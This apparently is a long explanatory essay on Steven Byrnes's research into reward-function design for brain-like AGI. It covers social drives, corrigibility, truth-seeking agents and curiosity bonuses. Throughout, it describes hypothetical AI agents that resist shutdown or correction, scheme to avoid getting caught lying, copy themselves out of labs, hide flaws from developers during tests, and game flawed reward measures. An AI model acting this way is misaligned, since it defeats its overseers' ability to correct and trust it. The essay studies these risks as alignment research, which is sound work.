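# Balancing a Prosocial or Corrigible Drive Against Other Drives in Brain-Like AGI

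## How a brain-like agent gets its motives

Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI that could invent technologies and run complex projects by learning and deciding in broadly the same way as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out in some detail what would motivate such a system. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes it as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns to do more of whatever earned a higher reward. The reward function is the code that calculates this number, and each of its terms is an innate drive. On Byrnes's account, evolution gave people their innate drives, including pain, hunger, curiosity and several concerned with other people. Programmers would have to write the drives for an AGI.

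Suppose the programmers write three reward terms. One rewards the agent for learning new things, one for progress on its task of designing a better solar cell, and one for the wellbeing of the people its actions affect. The wellbeing term is the intended drive, meant to make the agent care about people. One winter evening, the agent thinks of a plan to run a huge batch of simulations overnight, using electricity that the next town needs for heating. It would learn a great deal and finish the design weeks early, but the town would be cold all night.

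Whether the agent drops the plan depends on whether its code includes a wellbeing term, how much that term counts against the other two, what exactly the term measures, and what the agent has learned to want by the time it thinks of the plan.

### From a thought to a decision

In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his series introducing brain-like-AGI safety, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. He assigns more than 90 percent of the brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is random at first and becomes useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds the genome's specific rules, such as getting goosebumps in the cold or finding food more rewarding when undernourished, and it sends the Learning Subsystem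 its rewards. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, and the squirrel ends up burying nuts because its Steering Subsystem rewards different things.

Hardwired circuits can respond to a sweet taste or, in a mouse, to a dark blob expanding overhead. But they have no access to concepts like debt, popularity or soy sauce, because the Learning Subsystem has to discover these, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The same problem arises with the solar-cell agent's concepts of "town" and "heating", because its programmers write the reward code before the agent has learned them.

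Byrnes bridges the gap with what he calls Thought Assessors, learned predictors that read the agent's current thought and estimate which Steering Subsystem signal will follow. A decision then goes like this:

1. The Learning Subsystem proposes a thought, here "I will run the simulations tonight".
2. The Thought Assessors score it. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different signal: in a person, one might predict a sweet taste and another tears. The value function is the Thought Assessor that estimates how good the thought is overall.
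3. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with whatever it senses directly, such as pain or hunger, and sets the valence, a single good-or-bad score for the thought. Often it just accepts the value function's estimate. Sometimes it overrides it.
4. High valence keeps the thought in place, where it can call up further thoughts and drive action. Low valence clears it out, and the Learning Subsystem proposes something else.
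5. Events then produce actual rewards and other signals, and the Thought Assessors adjust so as to predict them better next time.

Much of this comparison happens one thought at a time. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and keeps whichever thought has the higher valence. The agent may likewise think of waiting until morning. But at the moment of choice nobody in the town is cold yet, so the reward function has no suffering to respond to. The decision depends largely on estimates the agent formed from earlier, possibly quite different experience.

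An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine *Asterisk* gathers some evidence that real brains work this way. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored its species-specific rules there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed separate compartments of a learning centre and would suit many assessors trained on different signals. The essay still calls the theory far from validated in its details. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those who would probably deny the theory's premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

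That dispute matters less to engineers than to neuroscientists, because programmers could build a two-part agent of this kind even if the brain works differently. But they would then lose the hope of copying from the brain a set of drives that makes most people care about one another.

### Adding up the drives

The simplest way to write a reward function with several drives is a weighted sum:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3 + ...

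The total reward at a given moment is r, and r1, r2 and r3 are the scores on the separate drives. Each w is a weight that sets how much one point on its drive adds to the total. For the solar-cell agent, r1 is the score for learning, r2 for the task and r3 for people's wellbeing.

In an invented example, the overnight plan scores 6 for learning, 5 for the task and −4 for wellbeing, while waiting until morning scores 2, 3 and 0. With every weight at 1, the agent chooses the plan, which totals 7 against 5 for waiting. If w3 rises to 2, the plan's total drops to 3 and the agent waits instead. The options tie at w3 = 1.5.

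Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the ranking, so doubling all three would leave it unchanged. Each weight also has to be read with the scale of its drive, since making the wellbeing score ten times as high and its weight a tenth as large gives the same agent. A weight large enough to stop one plan may not stop another. With w3 still at 2, a version of the plan that scored 20 for learning would total 17, and the agent would go ahead with it. Byrnes gives a more extreme example in *The technical alignment problem* (2026), where an AGI curious enough about the digits of π might want to wipe out humanity and cover the Earth in supercomputers to calculate more of them.

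The sum gives the reward that a plan would earn if carried out, but the agent can rely only on its Thought Assessors' estimates when it deliberates. Even if a programmer chose w3 perfectly, the agent's value function could still rate the overnight plan too highly.

### Which drives developers would install

The learning machinery won't produce concern for people if the reward function leaves it out. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its reward is zero at every step, it will emit random outputs forever; "it won't start fighting for justice", he writes in the announcement of his revised series. The agent's motives therefore depend heavily on which terms developers put in the reward function, and Byrnes sorts the candidates into three categories.

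Byrnes thinks the drives needed for general intelligence include curiosity and perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity. Other human drives include hunger, disgust, awe and fear of spiders, along with the social instincts beneath love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. Two drives in this second category, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, are his main candidates for the source of human kindness and pride. Newly invented drives are any others a programmer can think of, such as a reward for a rising bank balance or for a better solar cell. Byrnes also includes in this category a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says no one knows how to implement it. An intended drive could therefore be copied from humans or newly invented, but neither kind is ready to implement.

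He expects developers to install the drives that intelligence requires and the invented ones, and to leave out the human social instincts. In *Two subsystems*, he argues mostly from incentives. Researchers win jobs, grants and publications by building capable systems, and the quickest way to do that is to combine a working Learning Subsystem with whatever drives it needs to get going. Nobody knows how the brain implements altruism, and researchers can build a capable system without finding out. A reward for the bank balance takes a few lines of code and gives good results as long as the agent is too weak to borrow heavily or hack the bank. By the time it can do those things, the developers have built a company or published a series of papers around it.

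Much depends on the claim that intelligence does not require social instincts. Byrnes supports it with the example of high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understand science and people, make and carry out elaborate plans, and can answer questions about honour correctly without being moved by it. He also points to people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. All have general intelligence despite quite different social drives. These cases are good evidence that intelligence does not need the typical human set of social instincts, but weaker evidence that it needs none of them, since, as Byrnes acknowledges, sociopaths probably keep some social instincts and are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

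*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that researchers neglect the question of what the reward function should be. It says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximize the reward function. It makes a similar complaint about brain-inspired AI research. It credits Yann LeCun, and David Silver and Rich Sutton, with proposing reward functions for their planned agents, but considers the proposals unworkable.

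The forecast looks less secure given what AI companies do now. A commenter on the same post points out that developers already train language models on reward signals drawn from written specifications of good conduct, which another model interprets. In effect, this training already includes a prosocial term. Companies also have an obvious commercial interest in obedient agents. Byrnes's fallback argument is that developers who tried to add a drive for helpfulness or docility might not know how. This seems to me the stronger half of his case, and it would hold even if every developer were conscientious.

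### How the result can go wrong

Outer alignment is a match between what the designers want and what the reward function rewards. A penalty for lying falls short of this because the reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Adding a curiosity term to the reward function is also a small departure from outer alignment, since the designers want solar cells and safe people, not satisfied curiosity for its own sake.

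Inner alignment is a match between the reward function and the value function, so that the plans the agent finds attractive are the ones that would earn reward. Byrnes's clearest example of a mismatch is a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but the person's value function rates the plan as bad, so the reward never arrives to correct that rating. Most of us would call the refusal sensible, but it shows that a programmer who predicts an agent's behavior from its reward code may be wrong. The solar-cell agent could make the opposite error and overrate a plan to run more simulations, if doing so had always gone well before and had never left anyone cold.

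According to Goodhart's law, optimizing a measure of a goal is very different from optimizing the goal itself, because the measure goes up while whatever it omits suffers. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet factory that earned its bonus by the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. If the solar-cell agent's programmers measured wellbeing by thermostat readings, a larger w3 would strengthen the agent's motive to warm the thermostats.

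Instrumental convergence means that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. An agent that wants to invent a better solar cell or cure cancer has reason to avoid being switched off or reprogrammed, and to gather money and influence, even if nobody gave it a drive for those things. Byrnes ties this to consequentialist desires, which are about how the future turns out, and notes that people have both these and desires about how they act.

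The last problem makes the others harder to fix. Developers today handle a misbehaving agent by switching it off, editing the reward function and training it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent plans well enough to treat the edit as an obstacle. It may then hide the fault or copy itself somewhere developers can't reach. An agent with a working drive to accept correction would not do this, which is much of the reason to want such a drive.

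### Why language models may be a poor guide

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which are trained first to predict enormous quantities of human text and then trained further, partly by reward. They mostly follow instructions sensibly. A model asked to fix a program's memory leaks, for example, will seldom do so by deleting the program. But this doesn't show that Goodhart's law is no longer much of a threat.

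Byrnes thinks we can't infer how a brain-like agent would take requests from how language models do, because the two get their abilities in different ways. In *The technical alignment problem*, he argues that language models get theirs overwhelmingly from imitating what people write, so they tend to take requests the way people do. A brain-like agent would get its competence from reward and planning, so it would not inherit that habit. He also thinks developers could not simply borrow imitation from language models, because it would limit what the agent could do. In his view, language models cannot really figure things out beyond what people already know, as human societies have repeatedly done.

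Byrnes defended that last claim in March 2026 with a thought experiment, in the comments under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). A model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what it read. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of many unfamiliar concepts that build on one another, from scratch and in a limited number of steps. A person would spend weeks on the books and change as she learned. Another commenter replied that a model can write explanations to itself and build on those, and that training by reward could make it good at this.

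Mathematics has since provided a different kind of evidence. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. If going "beyond what people already know" means settling questions that no person had settled, language models now do it.

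Only a narrower version of Byrnes's view survives. He had also remarked in March that language models were not producing new and useful conceptual frames, and in August Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* said much the same of the results up to then. The Riemann proof may or may not change that. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the early reactions. One number theorist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, two others are already discussing what its new ideas could open up, and Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years. Human guidance also makes this harder to judge, since Alpöge steered Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. I would not rely much on the claim that language models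 are stuck inside human knowledge.

If language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety, a point made in the *Asterisk* essay. But Byrnes says in *Reward Function Design* that his warnings about reward apply equally to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating text. Such models would lose the protection he credits to imitation, and their developers would face the same choice of reward terms and weights.

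## Signals meant to make the agent care about people or accept correction

So far, the wellbeing term in the solar-cell agent's reward function has only a name and a weight. The programmers must still decide what the code will measure, and thermostat readings are not suitable. Byrnes considers signals that depend on what the agent is thinking. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward imitate human social instincts. A set of safety Thought Assessors would score each plan for qualities such as honesty.

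### Sympathy Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces both rewards to one circuit, which he thinks is in the human hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists have not yet identified it. The circuit responds to what another person seems to be feeling, and its effect depends on whether you see them as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
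|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the enemy row out of an AGI by fixing the setting at "friend". *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) mentions a possible problem with this. The circuit works partly by having the brain briefly simulate the other person's feelings, and an agent with no spite at all might simulate them badly.

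Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent believes that a friend feels good and negative when it believes that a friend feels bad. Byrnes uses a spider to explain why evolution might have made reward depend on beliefs. A hardwired circuit can recognize a large spider in plain view but not one hiding under the bed. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, the brain would soon learn to stop the unpleasantness by closing the eyes. He proposes that learned predictors feed into the reward function, so that the thought of a nearby spider is unpleasant too. In the same way, news of a distant friend's illness hurts even though you can't see the friend.

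Sympathy Reward makes picturing the cold town unpleasant for the solar-cell agent. This would help because the agent has to decide about the overnight simulations before anyone in the town is cold.

The resulting motive should be a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. Byrnes expects this consequentialist desire to go badly if it is strong and unopposed. A very capable agent might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with some material that feels bliss more efficiently. He sees a weaker form of the same desire in people. Sympathy gives us some reason to slip a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, but most of us don't, largely because of Approval Reward.

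Sympathy can also make an agent do too little. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so the agent can get relief either by helping or by thinking about something else, and people do both. Byrnes is puzzled that anyone keeps thinking about the suffering. Part of his answer is again Approval Reward, because people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate. Without something similar, the solar-cell agent might learn to avoid picturing the town when it plans its simulations.

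### Approval Reward

Approval Reward is positive when the agent believes that someone it likes or admires feels good while thinking about the agent. Praise triggers it, and so does realizing an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment. Imagined praise triggers it more faintly, but the agent can imagine praise at any time. In a passage reprinted in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes identifies the feeling with pride and guesses that a typical person may get this small reward 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

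Approval Reward can produce both consequentialist desires, such as wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, and desires about how one is acting right now, such as taking pride in being honest. Someone who wants to impress a friend may flatter or lie to do it. Byrnes attributes helpfulness and norm-following to Approval Reward, but also status-seeking, blame avoidance and sycophancy, so a programmer who installed it could not count on getting only the good motives.

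His best case for pride is the story of Alex and Hugh, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and wants his approval. A clever lie might win it, but when Alex considers lying, he imagines Hugh being appalled. The plan feels bad before Alex acts, even if he is sure that the real Hugh would never find out. He may still lie if other motives are strong enough.

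Byrnes takes the structure of this example from Abram Demski's discussion of an idea by Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers. An agent that tries to maximize a person's future verdict has reason to brainwash that person, but one that judges each plan by the person's present verdict does not, because the person would object now to being brainwashed.

For the solar-cell agent, the engineer who supervises it might play the role of Hugh. She could never inspect every plan the agent considers, so the agent would need a learned stand-in for her, which might come to differ from her. The stand-in would also be limited by her knowledge, but an agent inventing new technology will have ideas she can't follow. Byrnes has no solution to either problem and says the essay contains no plan. A commenter adds that if the imagined admirer drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

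*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* offers a rival explanation of norm-following. It describes a dedicated norm system, a set of mental mechanisms for learning a society's rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't. If people have such a system, an AGI with only Approval Reward would lack part of what makes people behave. One of Byrnes's readers raised a related doubt, that a wish for approval explains why people follow a norm better than it explains why anyone first punished a harmless breach. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who obstruct them. In his account, onlookers then learn that anger at a behavior signals disapproval of it, and start showing anger to win approval themselves.

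### Scoring plans for honesty and helpfulness

Byrnes has also considered rewarding good conduct more directly. Programmers could train Thought Assessors to estimate whether each plan involves being helpful, deceiving anyone, hurting anyone, having a large impact on the world, or tampering with the agent's own learning and motives. Another assessor would estimate whether the plan leads to a better solar cell. Some rule, not necessarily a simple sum, would combine the scores.

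The aim is to give the agent a preference about its own conduct. *Reward Function Design* reprints an older sketch in which an agent that wants paperclips also checks how well each plan fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" is essential because an agent that merely wanted humans to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back much later.

To train the assessors, programmers could show the agent many hours of video and label the moments when somebody lies, helps or gets hurt. But the videos show other people's behavior, so the agent might learn the wrong lesson. After watching Alice deceive Bob, it might come to dislike being deceptive itself, as its programmers want, or it might come to dislike deception by anyone. The second outcome would give it a motive to take control of people to stop them lying, and Byrnes would want such an agent switched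 off at once.

He calls this the first-person problem and has no firm answer to it. Programmers might find the part of the agent's world-model that represents the agent itself, and use it to turn judgments about Alice into judgments about the agent. They could instead let the agent act and label its actions, but some of those actions might be dangerous, and the labels would cover only the lies somebody noticed. People somehow turn judgments about others into judgments about themselves. For example, a teenager whose friends all wear green lipstick wants to wear it herself. Byrnes hopes that research on human social instincts will show how this happens.

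### Why the reward has to read thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Examples include points in a video game and the ratings used to train language models, which depend on the text the model produces. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that act cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

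A penalty for lying punishes only the lies that supervisors detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gains 2 points from each lie but loses 10 if caught, and that supervisors catch nine lies in ten. The average lie then earns 2 − (0.9 × 10) = −7 points, so an agent that could not tell which lies would be caught would learn to stop lying. But an agent that can tell which lies will go undetected gains 2 points each time it tells one of them. "Do not lie" predicts this agent's rewards fairly well, but less well than "do not get caught", so Byrnes expects the agent to become motivated to avoid getting caught.

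Supervisors could set traps and punish the agent for falling into them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which escapes fail, but he will still get on the bus if a riot leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside. Similarly, an agent that learned to enjoy breaking rules undetected would want to copy itself out of the lab if it were confident of success, since a powerful ally outside is useful for almost any goal.

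A commenter named Rohin objected that the supervisors need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and that trustworthy AI assistants might help them do this. In the example above, the outcome depends on whether the agent can tell which lies will succeed. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response, granting that assistants might keep an agent as powerful as they are from becoming more and more deceptive. He still thinks the agent would want to escape, much as a child who loves climbing may want to go to space without any chance of getting there.

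Rohin's objection seriously weakens Byrnes's claim that behaviorist rewards are "doomed". If an agent never finds a reliable pattern in what its supervisors miss, it has had little chance to learn that breaking rules leads to more reward. The claim is more plausible for agents that understand their supervisors better than the supervisors understand them.

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts could work even when nobody is watching. Byrnes illustrates this with a supernatural being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, whom he will never meet. No one else would ever find out, but he refuses because he would know, and the thought hurts. It would not hurt an agent with a behaviorist reward. He first attributed his reaction largely to the brain's person-detector, which keeps applying what it learned from people who were present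 but stops updating when they are absent. By July 2026 he thought this was not enough by itself, and that it mattered more that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy.

Another commenter noticed that the argument about detection also applies to an imperfect thought-reading reward. If the code checks for some internal sign of sincerity, the agent may learn to produce the sign without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, and pointed out that a curiosity reward is also non-behaviorist but doesn't protect against scheming. This objection is more serious than Rohin's because it applies to the proposed remedy. Under a thought-reading reward, hiding a deed from the supervisors is less useful, but an agent could still manage its own thoughts, as people do when they look away from suffering.

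### What programmers would have to build

*Notes on technical alignment* lists three ingredients for human-like social drives in an AGI. One is a set of concepts for human emotions that the reward code can find. The agent would learn a concept such as sadness for itself, so there would be no label for the code to look up. Programmers might give the agent emotions of its own and copy the brain's way of labelling them. Or they might let it watch people for a long time and then search its model for the right patterns. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. Both would be easier with a complete working model of human emotions, but nobody has one. He doesn't know how to get one soon or whether the available fragments would be enough.

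The agent also has to use those concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Software can already detect human speech, and programmers could make it mildly rewarding for the agent to pay attention to people. Finally, the resulting thoughts have to trigger the reward. Videos could help to set up Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs live people who react to the agent, for instance by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. Programmers could also choose whom the agent admires. Byrnes has rough proposals for directing the agent's attention and triggering the reward, but they depend on the labelled emotion concepts, which nobody has yet shown how to produce reliably.

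He calls this the social-instinct route. Developers would not know exactly what the finished agent wanted, but would trust it because they understood the drives that shaped its wants. On the controlled route, developers choose a particular motive, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to install it. The safety Thought Assessors belong to this route. Developers could also combine the two, for example by giving a task-directed agent some social instincts as a safeguard.

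The social-instinct route has the advantage that humans are existing examples of general intelligences that can be kind, at least sometimes, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. But an AGI would not grow up with a human body in a human community, and its programmers would probably understand only part of the circuitry they were copying, so they could not assume that it would turn out like a person. Byrnes has recommended research on both routes, though in July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about the controlled one.

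### Accepting correction or seeking the truth

Whichever route developers take, they have to decide what the agent should care about. Byrnes's July 2026 essay compares an agent that wants to be a helpful assistant, which is what he means there by corrigibility, with one that wants to work out the truth and tell people about it. He concludes that corrigibility is a worse target and harder to achieve.

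He reaches that view by asking what could make an agent helpful. An agent that wants people's approval now will flatter them, and one that wants their approval eventually has reason to brainwash them. An agent proud of being helpful in the ordinary sense will still tend to flatter, because most people don't think it's kind to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject. An agent proud of pressing the point when people are badly mistaken would be the truth-seeker he prefers.

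To explain how an AGI might develop that kind of pride, Byrnes considers how a person might become a proud wine expert. The person might admire friends who think highly of wine, or might love drinking it and come to admire others who share the taste. Byrnes distrusts the first route as a way to make an AGI honest. The supervisor reacts to how the agent comes across, so the agent will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He hopes instead that an innate dislike of confusion could grow into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully, as he believes it did for him.

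He admits this familiarity may be part of the appeal. He also expects the plan to fail, and favors it only because the others look worse to him. It could fail because people ignore what the agent tells them, or because the agent cares so much about the future that it escapes to act on its own conclusions.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a somewhat different sense of corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Byrnes's point about flattery applies less here, since people who are flattered into bad decisions are not really in control. His doubts about installing an abstract aim are harder to answer. He knows of no way to make a brain-like agent want a complicated goal described in words. Harms thinks corrigibility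 is a fairly simple concept, much simpler than human values, but reward code would still need a usable signal for it.

Harms's main argument is that developers might be able to repair a nearly corrigible agent, whereas an agent with nearly the right values could resist repair and cause a catastrophe. However, he now thinks that fixing a small flaw in an agent's corrigibility might require rebuilding much of its mind, and that without better theory, developers would soon stop noticing the remaining flaws.

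He has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of the human power that the agent was supposed to maximize. It took how well people's values fared in one imagined case and subtracted how well they fared in another, so an agent could raise its score by making the second case terrible. In that second case, people's actions matched their values, as they ordinarily do in real life.

In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms's former colleague Jeremy Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough attempt. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no one had tested Harms's proposal with benchmarks or training runs. Byrnes's truth-seeker proposal has been tested no more than Harms's.

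Harms would object to the solar-cell agent's reward function whatever its weights. In *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposal, he argues against training corrigibility as one desirable property among many. He fears that instrumental convergence towards the other goals would gradually erode the corrigibility. But developers of a brain-like agent may be unable to follow his advice if Byrnes is right that such an agent needs curiosity to become intelligent.

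## Curiosity and the other drives the agent needs to become capable

Byrnes argues that a brain-like agent needs curiosity because it starts out knowing very little. Its outputs are random and it has no concept of a solar cell, so it is very unlikely to earn the reward for designing a better one. Even on a far easier task, where the reward comes only after 20 correct moves in a row with four options each time, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success, it would learn nothing from the task reward.

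Reinforcement learning agents did much better at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, when researchers added a reward for reaching situations the agents had not seen before. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes cites this history and the curiosity that people seem to be born with. He assumes that AGI algorithms without a curiosity drive "just won't work", at least early in training. An agent needs experience before it can work out that information is useful.

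### Rewards for surprise and novelty

Many curiosity rewards depend on how wrong the agent's predictions are. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard version:

curiosity reward = ½ × (distance between prediction and outcome)²

Suppose the solar-cell agent heats a material and describes the result with two numbers, one for color and one for conductivity. It predicts 3 and 1, but the result is 5 and 2. The squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5, and the agent's reward is half that, 2.5. Next time it predicts 4.5 and 2, so the same result gives a reward of only ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Once it predicts the result perfectly, it gets no reward and can get more by trying another material.

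In practice the numbers come from a learned summary of what the agent perceives. Part of the training is to guess which action the agent took, given the situations before and after it, so the summary tends to keep whatever the agent can affect.

A simpler curiosity reward depends on how many times the agent has visited a situation. If the reward is 1/N on the Nth visit, the agent gets 1 the first time, 0.5 the second time and 0.1 the tenth. Both kinds of reward shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings.

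### The noisy TV

A prediction-error reward does not shrink if the agent finds something it can never learn to predict. The usual illustration is a television showing random static. Suppose one pixel takes the value 0 or 2 at random. The best prediction is 1, which is always wrong by 1, so the agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step it watches. The heated material gives only 0.125, and that reward is falling, so the agent stays in front of the television and learns nothing. Counting visits doesn't help, because almost every screenful of static is new.

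The learned summary gives some protection, since the agent can't control the static. That protection weakens if the agent gets the remote control, because its button presses then change the picture. Programmers could instead reward the agent for improving its predictions. The agent would then get no reward for watching static, since practice doesn't make static easier to predict.

Even so, the agent could get lost in patterns that it can learn. Byrnes's example is Rule 110, a simple recipe that turns one row of black and white cells into the next and produces endlessly complicated patterns. An agent might run it in its head forever, finding ever deeper patterns and ignoring the physical world. It might become equally absorbed in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore thinks an AGI might also need the drive to pay attention to people and speech, at least early in training. He cites evidence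 that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces and speech.

Paying attention to people is different from caring about them. An agent with only curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people might find them fascinating to experiment on, so the attention drive can't replace the intended prosocial drive.

### When curiosity competes with people's wellbeing

Byrnes's AGI that covers the Earth in supercomputers to calculate digits of π has in effect built its own noisy TV. No known pattern would help it guess the next digit without calculating it, so under the prediction-error formula its best guess is always 4.5, and each digit earns it about 4 points on average.

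Suppose that the computers take the town's electricity, which lowers wellbeing by 1,000 points per second. With equal weights, the curiosity reward outweighs the harm once the computers produce more than about 250 digits per second. Multiplying the wellbeing weight by 100 only raises the threshold to about 25,000 digits per second, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The number of people limits the harm, but the agent can keep adding computers to produce digits without limit. A cap on the curiosity score would prevent this, though the reward would then no longer be a plain weighted sum.

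Curiosity can also undermine the intended drive by leading the agent into unfamiliar situations, where its estimates of people's wellbeing are least reliable.

### Switching curiosity off

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes proposes switching the curiosity drive off once the agent no longer needs it. By then, an agent that wants a better solar cell will have learned that looking for information and surprises tends to help. It would calculate as many digits of π as the design required and then stop. He argues that switching the drive off would not make the agent less capable and should eventually make it more capable.

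He offers no experiment to support this, but research on video games provides some indirect evidence. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained on the game score alone with agents that also received a novelty bonus. The bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, but in James Bond the agents without it did much better. They attribute this to curiosity distracting an agent when the score already gives it enough guidance.

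That supports the idea that curiosity eventually gets in the way. It doesn't show that learned information-seeking can replace the innate drive, because these game-playing agents don't reason about what they need to find out. Replacing the drive seems least likely to work in new fields of research. An agent learns that information is useful from cases where it turned out to be useful, usually fairly soon after the agent found it. If a line of research might take decades to produce anything, an agent with no liking for discovery could reasonably drop it. That might not matter much for an AGI working on solar cells, but it could be a real loss in one meant to invent all kinds of things.

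The switch would sometimes protect the town. With all weights at 1, the overnight plan from the earlier example beat waiting 7 points to 5. Without the learning term, the plan scores 1 and waiting scores 3, so the agent waits. But an experienced agent also values knowledge because it helps with its task. If it expected the overnight results to be worth more than 2 extra points to the design, it would run the plan anyway.

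It is hard to know when to switch off the agent's curiosity. If developers do it too early, the agent may never become competent, and if they do it too late, they have a very capable agent that still wants to satisfy its curiosity at other people's expense. Byrnes suspects they would have to find the right moment by trial and error. They might train five copies, switch curiosity off in one copy each after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 months, and compare the results. But the 16-month copy might be clever enough to escape from the test, or to hide its curiosity so well that the developers concluded waiting longer was better.

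A safer approach would be to start with the shortest period and stop at the first copy that is good enough. That works only if ability rises gradually from one copy to the next, and if developers stop even when a later copy would probably be more useful. Byrnes admits he has no great answer.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Programmers could instead keep a bonus on permanently but design it so that it never changes which behavior is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this is possible with potential-based shaping. The programmer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives the bonus

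F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the agent's best policies (rules for choosing actions) unchanged, whatever the environment and the other rewards. They also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in at least some environments.

The proof depends on cancellation, because the agent gains a situation's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a long run, only the starting point's potential remains, which the agent's actions don't affect.

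In a simple example, γ is 1 and an untested material has a potential of 0, a tested one 3 and a fully understood one 5. The agent earns 3 and then 2 as it studies a material, but loses 5 when it moves on to an untested one, so the whole cycle earns it nothing.

An ordinary curiosity reward would instead reward the move to a new material. Prediction errors and visit counts never give a negative reward, so nothing cancels the reward the agent gets from the television. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that most curiosity methods do nothing to keep the bonus consistent with long-run task reward. A badly weighted bonus can therefore make an agent perform worse at its task than it would with no bonus.

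Programmers would find it difficult to write potentials for an agent that invents things. They would need to know in advance which lines of research were promising, and their code could not refer to concepts the agent had yet to learn. Under the theorem, potentials also preserve the best policy for the rest of the reward function, even if that part is flawed. If the wellbeing term measures thermostat readings, the best policy will still be to warm the thermostats. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent's learned value function will favor the best policy.

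### Tuning the bonus automatically

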